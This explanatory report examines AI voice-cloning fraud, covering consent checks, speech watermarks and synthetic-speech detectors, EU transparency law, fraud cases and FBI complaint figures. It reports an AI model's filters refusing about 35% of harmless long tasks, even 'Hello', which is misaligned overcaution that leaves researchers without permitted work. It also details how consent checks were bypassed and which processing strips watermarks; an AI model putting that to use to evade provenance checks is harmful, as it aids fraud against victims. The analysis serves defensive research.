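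Speechify has added a check that does not seem to work. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to act against the company. Law students at UCLA who tested the service for the complaint found that it now asked users to read a script aloud but accepted a recording of different words. Users could also skip the reading by uploading a file, though they still had to tick a box.

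The students then gave Speechify scripts based on well-known scams, including a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild asking for bail money. Speechify generated audio for all of them without a warning. The service also let the students clone a public figure's voice without permission, although its rules forbid deceptive clones.

The Consumer Federation of America wants regulators to penalise Speechify, so it had a reason to look for failures, and its draft presents only one side. But the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat. They also show where a voice service could check the words it is asked to speak. A grandchild's plea for bail is ambiguous in a text request, but more suspicious when a user has just uploaded someone's voice and wants the plea spoken in it. A filter could hold such a recording for review without blocking every fictional plea.

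PlayHT is no longer available. ElevenLabs, a competitor, reports in *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026* that Meta bought the company in July 2025 and shut down its service that December.

Newer services vary in the same way. *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev and colleagues, 2026) reports that HeyGen, a company that makes talking videos, requires verified consent from the voice's owner and removes a voice if the owner asks. HeyGen's software and staff also review what users upload and generate. The paper does not report how often these checks fail. Alania-2 requires the live reading only for higher-quality clones. For an instant clone, which needs three to 30 seconds of audio, the user only has to state that the speaker agreed. Saygili and colleagues describe this as a gap and plan to add a live check.

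Putting safeguards on the best voice clones first may be the wrong priority for preventing fraud, though many companies have reason to do it because those clones copy a voice most closely. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually accepted clones made from two short recordings as the real speaker, so a criminal may not need a better one.

### What developers say they have caught

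Developers also publish reports on the abuse they find. Business Insider's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms* summarises a recent one from OpenAI. A group in Cambodia used ChatGPT in a romance scam against Indonesian men. The group generated logos for a fake dating service and pictures of women who did not exist, used chatbots to build trust, and moved victims to Telegram, where it demanded increasingly large payments. The scam defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI also banned accounts that posed as law firms and US law enforcement and produced false credentials.

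This case shows why refusals alone are not enough. A logo for a dating service and a picture of a woman are both normal requests. They look criminal only when seen together, so a developer also needs to monitor the account. Monitoring can be slow, and the gang's monthly toll suggests that many people had lost money before OpenAI stopped it.

Heiding and Lermen cite two earlier reports from 2025. In one, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks that used its models. In the other, Anthropic described similar work against the misuse of Claude. OpenAI's total is not specific to fraud, and one network could be a few people or a large criminal business.

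These reports are good evidence that criminals use mainstream AI services despite the safeguards, and that developers catch some of them. The reports cannot show what share of these criminals the developers catch. If OpenAI bans twice as many scammers next year, its detection may have improved, or there may be more scammers. The reports also do not show what banned users do next.

Companies choose which cases to publish and prefer those in which they succeeded. More useful reports would include how long each account was active before the ban, how much money victims lost in that time, and how many cases the company learned about from victims or police instead of its own monitoring. Developers could also hire outsiders to pose as scammers and report how many the monitoring caught, which would give a detection rate, at least for the methods the testers used.

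### The cost to honest users

Honest users far outnumber scammers, so even a fairly accurate filter can block more honest requests than fraudulent ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests for messages asking relatives for money, 1,000 of them from scammers. A filter that blocks 90% of the scammers' requests and 5% of the honest ones would block 900 scam requests and 49,950 honest ones, or about 55 honest requests for each scam request. If it blocked only 0.1% of honest requests, it would block about one for each scam request.

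The filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, are an example of over-blocking, though they targeted dangerous biology and hacking, not fraud. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the people running one test of long tasks reported that the model refused about 35% of them. The filters had flagged science questions and passed the work to an older model. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a disease researcher who triggered the filter with messages as innocent as "Hello". The Register could not establish whether the filters wrongly blocked more than 5% of requests.

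Developers may accept many false alarms to prevent a biological attack. The same rate would be harder to justify for fraud, because each case does less damage and a scammer who is refused can often write the message without AI. Better training can reduce the trade-off between stopping harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

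Instead of refusing, a service might write the grandchild's message as part of a story, ask what the user needs it for, or limit how many versions one account can generate. A thief can remove the story around the message or lie about its purpose, but a limit on versions would barely affect a novelist, who needs only one or two.

Consent checks usually inconvenience honest users even less, because honest users can pass them. Reading one sentence aloud takes a few seconds, and anyone the software wrongly rejects can try again. A consent check is therefore a better tradeoff than a broad refusal to write emotional or urgent messages.

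But some people with good reasons to clone a voice cannot read a sentence aloud. They may have lost their speech to illness or injury and have only old recordings to rebuild their voice from. ElevenLabs names these users among the main beneficiaries of its technology. A service could help them through a separate process in which staff check medical documents or speak to the family. Staff would need to be careful, because a criminal with a recording of someone else's voice could claim to be such a patient.

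## Tests of watermarks and provenance labels on speech

Watermarks on AI-generated speech usually survive ordinary compression, but many disappear when another AI program reprocesses the recording. A watermark that survives can expose a fraudulent call only if the criminal used a service that adds one and someone at the receiving end checks for it. Watermarks are more useful after a fraud, when investigators have a recording and want to know where the voice came from.

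### How a speech watermark works

Most current speech watermarks use two neural networks that designers train together. The embedder makes tiny changes to a recording, and the detector looks for those changes. During training, the designers damage the marked recordings, for example by adding noise, so that the embedder learns to put the changes where the detector can still find them.

*Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of detector. One scores how likely a recording is to contain a watermark. The other reads a hidden message, a string of ones and zeros, and counts how many of these bits match the message the service is known to use. For both, someone has to choose the threshold above which a recording counts as marked.

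Suppose a service hides the same 16-bit message in everything it generates. In an unmarked recording, the detector reads random bits, and each has a 50% chance of matching. If the threshold is 14 matching bits, about 0.2% of unmarked recordings cause a false alarm. Now suppose a bad phone line damages a marked recording, so that the detector reads each bit correctly only 75% of the time. It will find the watermark in about 20% of such recordings. Lowering the threshold to 13 bits would raise the detection rate to about 40%, but false alarms would rise to about 1.1%.

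Because the threshold matters so much, researchers usually compare watermarks at the same false-alarm rate, most often 1%. At that rate, detecting a watermark 1% of the time is no better than guessing.

The hidden message can also identify a particular model or customer. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 messages, but checking a recording against many of them makes a chance match more likely. If a service gave each of 1,000 customers a different message and kept the 14-bit threshold, an unmarked recording would match at least one customer about 88% of the time. Identifying a customer therefore requires a longer message or a stricter threshold than showing that a clip is synthetic.

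A stronger watermark survives more processing but is easier to hear. O'Reilly and colleagues report that designers often keep the watermark 20 to 30 decibels below the speech, or between a hundredth and a thousandth of its power. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) measured the trade-off in *CRAW* using PESQ, an automatic sound-quality score with a maximum of about 4.5. An existing watermark scored 4.0, but its score fell to 3.1 when they trained it to withstand more kinds of processing. They got it back to 4.0 with several changes, such as leaving the watermark out of the parts of the sound where it lowered the score most.

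Good watermarks are practically inaudible. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela and colleagues, 2026), 26 people compared watermarked recordings with the originals and rated their quality. For every watermark tested, the average difference in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why a phone call carries no provenance metadata

Software that generates audio can attach provenance metadata, a label stating that AI made the audio, and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the label is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. The best-known standard for these labels is C2PA.

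These labels are hard to forge, but they are easily lost because they are attached to the file, not to the sound itself. During a call, Ruth's phone receives a stream of compressed speech rather than a file, and there is no reason for the network to send information about where the sound came from. If the attackers play a labelled recording of Martin's cloned voice, the label stays on their computer.

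Metadata could help when a cloned voice arrives as a file, such as a voice message in a chat app, but only if the app keeps the label and shows it to the user. On a live call, only a watermark in the sound itself can reach the listener.

### Which kinds of processing destroy a watermark

O'Reilly and colleagues tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips from 20 speakers. Juvela and colleagues tested two of them, AudioSeal and WavMark, and several new versions of their own on 1,000 longer recordings. The table shows the share of watermarked recordings that the detectors found at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

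| Processing | O'Reilly and colleagues, five watermarks | Juvela and colleagues, AudioSeal and WavMark | Juvela and colleagues, best new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or Opus compression | 64–100% | 100% | 87–97% |
| Removal of high frequencies | 100% for four, 0% for one | 100% | 69% |
| Echo | 83–100% | 82–100% | 25% |
| Low-bitrate neural codecs | 0–44% | 0–2% | 63–84% |
| Denoisers | 0–4% | not tested | not tested |

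MP3 and Opus are ordinary codecs, programs that compress sound by discarding detail that people barely hear. A neural codec uses AI to reduce speech to a much shorter code, then rebuilds the sound from it. The rebuilt speech keeps the words and the voice but loses most of the tiny changes the embedder made to add the watermark.

Low-bitrate neural codecs brought detection close to zero for four of the five watermarks that O'Reilly and colleagues tested. The fifth kept a detection rate of 37% to 44% against three of the four codecs, although they say detection fell close to zero for every watermark. The fifth also did worst against ordinary compression, so it would be a poor choice for a phone call.

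Compression during a normal call would probably leave most watermarks intact. Many internet-calling apps compress speech with Opus, and ordinary phone lines remove high frequencies, which four of the five watermarks survived. Chernin and Fetaya point out that calls and video meetings also routinely pass through noise-reduction software, which could remove a watermark by accident.

*The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that risk. The researchers tested six watermarking methods, whose detectors found 99.5% to 100% of the watermarks in unaltered recordings. They then ran the watermarked recordings through six programs that clean up speech. After four of the programs, average detection was still between 93% and 99.7%. The other two programs, which use a language model to regenerate the speech, removed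 nearly all the watermarks except those from a method called AlignMark, which were still detected 28% of the time after one program and 9.5% after the other. AlignMark's watermarks probably survive more often because they change the sound more.

The much lower figures for denoisers in the table come from treating denoising as a deliberate attack. Zhong and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, and the strongest ones cut detection of all six watermarks to 8% or less. These attacks required no knowledge of how the watermark worked. A watermark is therefore fairly safe from accidental damage during a call but not from a criminal who wants to remove it. Removing it would take some technical skill and would be harder during a live conversation than in a voicemail.

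All three studies processed recordings on a computer. A real call may combine a loudspeaker, a noisy room, two kinds of compression and a denoiser. A watermark that survives each of these alone might not survive the combination. Playing watermarked voice clones through real phone networks and running the detectors on the received audio would be an inexpensive way to test this.

### Newer designs that last longer

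Watermarks tend to resist the kinds of damage their designers trained them on. Juvela and colleagues trained one version against a single neural codec, EnCodec. Detectors then found the watermark in 99.7% of recordings processed with EnCodec, but in no more than 7% of those processed with any of five other neural codecs. They found it in only 21% of unprocessed recordings. Training against two newer codecs at once gave the much better results in the table's last column, although echo still removed the watermark from three out of four recordings.

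Mou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DuraMark*, tried a different approach and put the watermark in the rhythm of the speech. Their system divides speech into short, equal frames and gives every syllable either an odd or an even number of them, following a hidden sequence. If a syllable would naturally have the wrong kind of number, the system makes it one frame longer or shorter. The detector measures the syllables and works out, in simplified form:

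score = (syllables that match the sequence − syllables that do not) ÷ all syllables

About half the syllables in unmarked speech match by chance, so its score is close to 0. If 36 of 40 syllables match, the score is 0.8. Neural codecs have to preserve the timing of speech to sound natural, so they also preserve this watermark. The watermark scored above 95% in every test, while AudioSeal averaged 70%. Detection works better on longer clips because a high score is less likely to occur by chance. When the detector had to transcribe the speech itself, it detected 94% of watermarked clips with 17 to 32 syllables and 99% of those with 33 to 64.

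So far, only tests in Mandarin have shown that this design works, and a company has to build it into the voice generator. Mou and colleagues also did not test some kinds of processing that other studies include, such as changes in playback speed.

CRAW, a watermark by Chernin and Fetaya, can be added to any existing recording. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked clips that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. CRAW scored between 0.84 and 0.99 across 22 kinds of processing. If the tests used equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips, the detector found about 73% of the marked ones in the worst test. The older watermark that CRAW builds on scored 0.03 in that test.

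*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) builds a watermark into the compact code that a neural codec uses. On a detection measure where guessing scores 0.5, it averaged 0.88 after speech passed through neural codecs, compared with 0.70 for AudioSeal. But it scored only 0.50 after one codec that compresses speech especially heavily. Reading the watermark's hidden message is harder than detecting the watermark. After one common codec setting, NeuMark's detector read 98% of individual bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 16 bits of the message correctly only about 72% of the time.

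These designs improve on earlier ones and weaken the case that speech watermarks cannot work. However, each team tested its own design with its own measure, so the scores do not show which is best. AudioSeal was also trained to withstand many kinds of damage before other researchers found neural codecs that defeat it. The new designs need the same kind of independent testing.

### How many cloned calls a watermark could expose

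A watermark that always survived would still miss every clone that never had one. Suppose 40% of the cloned voices used in fraud come from services that add watermarks, and 90% of those watermarks survive the call:

0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

Watermark detection could catch at most 36% of the cloned calls. Making the watermark indestructible would raise that share only to 40%, but it would rise to 72% if services that produce another 40% of the clones added watermarks. Criminals could lower it again by switching to generators that don't add watermarks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose whether to mark its output.

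The 36% also applies only if a detector runs on every call. If it runs on one call in ten, the share falls to 3.6%. Someone would have to build detection into phones, calling apps or company switchboards, and the owner would have to let software analyse private conversations.

Detectors also usually work on only one company's watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a file to each AI company's tool. A phone that ran 20 such detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise an alarm on about 18% of genuine calls if the errors were independent. A system shared across companies would need much stricter thresholds or a signal indicating which detector to use.

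A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a voice is real. Suppose, as before, that Ruth expects 10% of urgent requests to pay a new account to be fraudulent and that every fraudster uses a clone. If the detector catches 36% of clones and falsely flags 1% of real voices, a call with no detected watermark still has a 6.7% chance of being fraudulent. If Ruth instead judged the voice herself, as accurately as the volunteers in Barrington's experiment, a call she thought was real would have a slightly lower chance, roughly 6%. A detected watermark is much more informative because it raises the chance of fraud from 10% to 80%.

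Any warning system should therefore report only the watermarks it finds. If a phone displayed "no AI detected" on calls without one, people might take it as proof that the caller was genuine. A watermark is not proof of fraud either, because a company may use a synthetic voice for customer service.

### Detectors that look for traces of synthesis

Developers train other detectors on real and synthetic speech to pick up statistical differences between the two. These detectors need no watermark, so they can catch clones from open-weight models and from services that don't add one. That makes them the only automatic check on the voice that a criminal cannot avoid by choosing another generator.

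Detectors trained to recognize synthetic speech are less dependable than a watermark that remains in the audio. O'Reilly and colleagues note that these detectors perform poorly on speech from generators that were not in their training data, and according to Wu and colleagues, they can get worse as synthetic speech improves. Companies that sell them have to keep retraining them, while a watermark detector looks for the same signal however natural the voice becomes.

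Because calls with cloned voices are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of clones with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 clones but also raise an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be true, so users would soon learn to ignore them.

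The share of alarms that are true depends on how common clones are among the calls it checks:

true share = *b* × *s* ÷ [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Here *b* is the share of calls that are cloned, *s* is the share of cloned calls the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The detector is the same throughout the table, and only the calls change.

| Share of checked calls that are cloned | Share of alarms that are true |
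|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

The detector would be useless if it ran on every phone, because its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be true. It could be valuable on a few risky calls. Ruth's employer, for example, could run it only when a caller asks for a payment to a new account.

Continuous monitoring makes false alarms harder to avoid. The detector from the FTC's contest judges a call in two-second chunks, and a five-minute call has 150 of them. If each chunk of genuine speech had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 78% of genuine calls would cause at least one. A practical detector would have to combine its results over many seconds, and the caller might already have made the request by then.

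The 95% in this example may also be too high for a phone call, since detectors do much worse on real deepfakes than on laboratory tests. If Ruth's detector caught only half of the clones and had a 5% false-alarm rate, just over half of its alarms on urgent payment calls would be true. When it raised no alarm, the chance of fraud would still be about 5.5%. She would need to call Martin back in either case.

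### What European law requires

In August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to require AI companies to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines list realistic speech in a particular person's voice as content that a provider must mark.

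A provider must also give people who hear a recording a way to check it for a hidden mark. The Commission says the marking and detection must withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, but only as far as is technically feasible, with allowance for cost. The law therefore does not require a watermark that survives every alteration or attack, and the tests above suggest that no company could yet supply one.

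The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Code takes the view that no single technique meets all the legal requirements, so it generally asks for two layers. For audio, these are an inaudible watermark and signed metadata, but only the watermark remains on a phone call. The Code also commits companies to provide free detection tools.

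| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The EU publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Generators that were already on the market must mark their output |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the Code must make their detection systems work together |

Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, expects the last of these dates to matter especially for watermark detection. According to IPTC, companies can meet the commitment through either a common standard for directing queries or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Either would reduce the need to run 20 detectors on one call. The deadline for older generators has only just passed, so nobody can yet tell whether Article 50 has affected fraud.

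By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section on marking, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the voice company Resemble AI and the video company Synthesia, but not ElevenLabs. Resemble AI is the only one of the six voice-cloning services audited by Consumer Reports in 2025 that is listed under its own name.

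A company can obey the law without signing the code of practice. It then has to show by other means that it complies, and regulators will probably ask it for more information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The list of signatories therefore shows which services have publicly promised to follow the code, not which ones add watermarks.

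Several exceptions matter for fraud:

- **Open-source components.** A complete open-source AI system has to follow Article 50, but a model released as a component for others to build on does not. The Commission only encourages its developer to add marks. Criminals could use such a model to make unmarked clones.
- **Foreign services.** A provider outside the EU is not bound merely because someone uses its output in Europe in a way that it did not foresee or allow. A service that does not sell to Europeans may therefore have no duty to mark a clone that a criminal uses to call one.
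- **Live content.** A provider may leave out the mark when people experience the content immediately and nobody records it, but only if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed know that AI is involved. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality. A secret voice clone on a phone call would fail the condition about telling people.
- **Assistive voices.** Some technology that lets people with disabilities speak in a customised synthetic voice needs no mark. This is reasonable, but it means that an honest caller's synthetic voice may be unmarked too.

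### What a fraudster has to fear

Article 50 does little to deter fraudsters directly. It requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, and the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. A career criminal who clones Martin's voice would therefore seem to have a legal duty to tell Ruth that it is artificial, but he will ignore it. He already risks prison for fraud, and police would have to find him before anyone could fine him.

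The law puts more pressure on companies. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A large service that sells voice clones in Europe therefore has good reason to watermark them, and customers who misuse the service then leave evidence behind.

Article 50 also requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. A commercial AI phone agent that announced this at the start of a call would be little use to someone pretending to be Martin. But a criminal can build an AI caller that makes no announcement, as the ViKing experiment did.

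### Tracing a clip afterwards

Watermarks are most useful once somebody has a recording. Suppose Ruth's company records its calls, and she discovers the fraud the next day. An investigator can run several detectors on the recording without worrying about delay, and a false alarm wastes a few hours of work instead of interrupting a genuine call. If one detector finds a watermark, the police know which service to ask for account details, payment records and other clips made by the same customer. The service can also close the account before the criminal uses it again.

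Zhong and colleagues point out that detectors looking for traces of synthesis may show that speech is artificial but not where it came from. Some services already make it possible to trace speech to its source. For example, Resemble AI's widely used Chatterbox system adds a watermark called Perth by default.

The watermark may identify only the service that generated the speech, not the customer who used it. The Commission says that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Identifying the customer then depends on the service's other records, which may contain little, since most services in the Consumer Reports audit asked for no more than a name and an email address.

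Investigators should also treat a watermark as a lead, not as proof. Zhong and colleagues cite research in which attackers replaced a genuine watermark with a forged one. Such a forgery could lead police to the wrong company. Many victims will have no recording to check, because few people record calls from relatives.

Voice services could also use watermarks before a fraud takes place. If a criminal tries to pass one service's consent check with a clone made by another, a watermark that survives in the recording would let the first service reject it. The service would control when the check happens and could ask an honest customer to try again after a false alarm, so this may be an easier use of watermarks than monitoring phone calls.

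## Fraud cases and complaint records

In the documented cases, a cloned voice or face was one part of a longer deception that relied mostly on ordinary lies, pressure and demands for secrecy. Complaints that mention AI accounted for about 4% of the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. Most of that money was lost to investment fraud rather than to callers posing as bosses or relatives. Case reports and complaint records both miss many frauds, and they probably miss more AI-written messages than cloned voices.

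### The Arup video call

In 2024 a Hong Kong finance worker at Arup, a British engineering firm, paid HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to fraudsters posing as his colleagues. According to Arshad, the worker suspected phishing at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and several other people, who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

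Training tries to produce the suspicion this worker had, but the money was still lost because he settled his doubts with evidence the attackers supplied. Until recently, seeing several colleagues on a video call was a sensible way to check an odd message, and staff may still think it is. A course that tells them to confirm requests "by phone or video" could make things worse unless it specifies a call-back check. A second approver who had not been on the call might also have stopped the payment.

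### The $129 million indictment

The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a fuller account of a similar fraud. It announces charges against three men whom police in Spain and Britain arrested between June and September. The United States is seeking their extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

The group allegedly stole more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee, often in accounting, received an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes his face, in a phone or video call. Next, the employee was told to contact a lawyer, also an impostor, who eventually gave the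 wire transfer instructions.

Much of this was ordinary acting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), one defendant mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included lines meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate lawyers too, but an employee who had never spoken to the lawyer had no real voice to compare it with. The demand for secrecy may have mattered more, because a colleague who heard about the deal could have questioned it.

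The group targeted thousands of companies, and few of them seem to have paid. Prosecutors list losses for six victims, averaging about $5.3 million and ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million came from about 24 companies, roughly 1% or less of those targeted. The number of victims could be higher, since prosecutors may have listed the larger losses.

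A gang that takes $5 million per victim can profit even if 99 of 100 attempts fail. If training had reduced compliance by 12%, the relative reduction in clicks at UC San Diego Health, about 21 of those 24 victims would still have been defrauded.

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) gives details of the New York case mentioned earlier. In October 2024, an employee at an investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee contacted a supposed lawyer and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

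Edelson does not say why the department acted, so it may have followed a routine rule or been lucky. But its staff had presumably not spent days talking to a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer, so they could assess the payment without first having to stop believing the story.

The companies that did pay had little time to get their money back. The group allegedly used bank accounts in nine countries and then converted the money into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors have not said whether anyone recovered any of it.

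### A false kidnapping

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like her daughter crying and saying that she loved her mother and was scared, before the voice cut off.

Arshad writes that the man kept Del Mastro on the phone for five hours. The man asked whether anyone was with her, ordered her not to speak and told her to leave the house immediately. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. Finally, he sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she could not find her there, she rang her daughter's phone and learned that her daughter had been at work all day.

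That call would have ended the fraud at any point in the five hours, and the man's orders served to prevent it. The voice was on the line only briefly. After that, the man relied on threats and constant instructions, which kidnapping hoaxers could use long before voice cloning existed.

Del Mastro would have found it hard to use a secret family word, the defence Arshad's article recommends, because the voice cut off before she could question it. She could have demanded that the man put her daughter back on, but a frightened parent may not dare to test someone who is threatening her child. Families who choose a secret word should probably also agree to try to reach the missing person directly, whatever the caller says.

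### A voicemail from the sheriff's office

In October 2026, scammers left a Florida resident a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser, an officer at the Osceola County sheriff's office, and also used his picture. Cole (2026) calls Moser the sheriff in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, but the local news report she links to attributes the voice to a sheriff's captain. The message was part of a common scam in which callers claim that the victim has missed jury duty or is wanted for arrest. Cole does not report that the resident paid anything.

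The same scam circulates without any known use of AI. Cole found reports from Georgia and Pennsylvania within the same week that did not mention voice cloning, though in some the callers reportedly sounded like local officers. A good mimic, or just someone with the right accent and an official tone, may be convincing enough without AI.

Cloning probably helps less with this kind of impersonation than with the others, because most residents have never spoken to the officer and would not notice if the voice were wrong. The officer's real name and photograph may be just as persuasive as a cloned voice. The clone becomes more useful if a cautious resident looks the officer up online and compares the voicemail with a video.

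### How strong the evidence of AI is

The evidence that criminals used AI varies widely in strength across these four cases. The Arup case is the most convincing, because several familiar colleagues appeared on a video call, which is hard to explain without synthetic or manipulated video. In the $129 million case, a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges, but prosecutors have not yet had to prove them. The Florida case rests on a sheriff's statement.

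In the kidnapping case, the main evidence of voice cloning is that a terrified mother recognised her daughter's voice. She may well have heard a clone, but an accomplice sobbing on a poor phone line might also have convinced her, since crying can hide much of what makes a voice recognisable. A recording, like the voicemail in the Florida case, would be easier to test.

None of the four accounts names the tool that made the voice. Bot Mutiny points out that the prosecutors' release on the $129 million scheme does not identify the technology. This leaves a large gap in the case for restricting AI services, because a stronger consent check could have hindered the gang only if they used a commercial service.

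Police who seize a gang's computers can often find out which programs it used. Publishing that information for even 20 or 30 cases would do more to settle the argument over model restrictions than publicising another large loss.

The accounts also don't record whether the victims had received training, so they can't show that training failed. The Arup case shows only that suspicion can fail to prevent fraud when it isn't followed by an independent check.

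### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026) contains its first count of AI-related complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online fraud and other cybercrime. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 were AI-related, or about 2.2%. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%.

The table compares AI-related losses with total losses for the types of fraud most relevant here. The shares are calculated from the FBI's figures.

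| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support fraud | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
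| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up about 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes criminals using AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or business leaders seem to endorse an investment. Some of these videos contain cloned voices, but the deception differs from a call to Ruth, the invoice clerk in the earlier example. The victim usually believes in an investment, often for weeks, and never thinks a relative or boss is calling.

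Business email compromise is much closer to Ruth's case. This FBI category includes fraudulent payment requests made with cloned voices as well as by email. Only 135 of the category's 24,768 complaints were AI-related. Their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category, but one or two companies could easily account for the higher average. A single fraud the size of Arup's would make up 85% of the $30.3 million in AI-related losses.

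The FBI reports losses of more than $5 million to family-emergency, or "distress," scams. It discusses the use of cloned voices in these scams but does not make clear whether the $5 million includes cases without AI. Even if all of it came from cloned voices, that would be about 0.6% of AI-related losses. Financial losses do not measure all of the harm, however. Del Mastro lost $5,400 and also spent five hours believing that her daughter might die.

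People over 60 lost $352 million, or 39%, of the AI-related total. Their share of all reported losses was almost the same, at 37%, so these figures are no evidence that AI-related fraud affects older people much more than other fraud does. Arshad cites a Gallup survey that found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to scams.

The FBI's figures for AI-related complaints have an unexplained gap. Each complaint is supposed to have exactly one crime type, but the complaints listed by type add up to only about 13,500, with losses of $799 million. The other 8,900 complaints, with losses of $95 million, do not appear under any type. The tables for all crimes have a similar gap, so the problem is not specific to AI. If all of the missing $95 million belonged to business email compromise, the AI-related share of losses from that crime would rise from 1% to about 4%.

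The count also cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not track AI-related complaints in earlier years. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if nobody had lost anything to AI-related fraud in 2024, the $893 million would explain only about a fifth of that increase.

### Why the count could be too high

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, a much looser test than showing that a criminal used AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) presents the $893 million as money that scammers took using AI, but the label is not enough to establish that.

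Investment fraud is the category most likely to contain false positives. Someone who lost money to a fake company promising profits from an "AI trading robot" would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the robot did not exist and the criminals wrote every message themselves. The FBI does not say how many complaints are like this. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses, so even a moderate number of false positives could change the total a lot. If half of the investment losses were false positives, the total would fall from $893 million to about $577 million.

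Victims may also assume that criminals used AI. People who have seen news about voice cloning can easily use it to explain why they believed a caller, and being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a convincing stranger. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but they usually have no recording and may have to rely on the victim's account.

### Why the count could be too low

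SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, takes the opposite view and calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The article is right that many victims never learn that criminals used AI. A well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so the victim has little reason to mention AI in a complaint.

The FBI reports $632 million in AI-related losses from investment fraud, out of more than $8 billion overall. It says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That claim goes too far, because the gap is just as consistent with criminals not needing AI. In the same report, the FBI attributes $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, largely run by criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. These organisations may also use AI, but they already have thousands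 of workers.

Many victims do not report scams to the FBI. The Gallup survey estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, nearly four times the $17.7 billion that the FBI recorded for online fraud. Respondents linked AI or a deepfake to 12% of the scams they described. If that share applied to all 15 million victims, about 1.8 million people would have experienced such a scam, 80 times the number of AI-related complaints.

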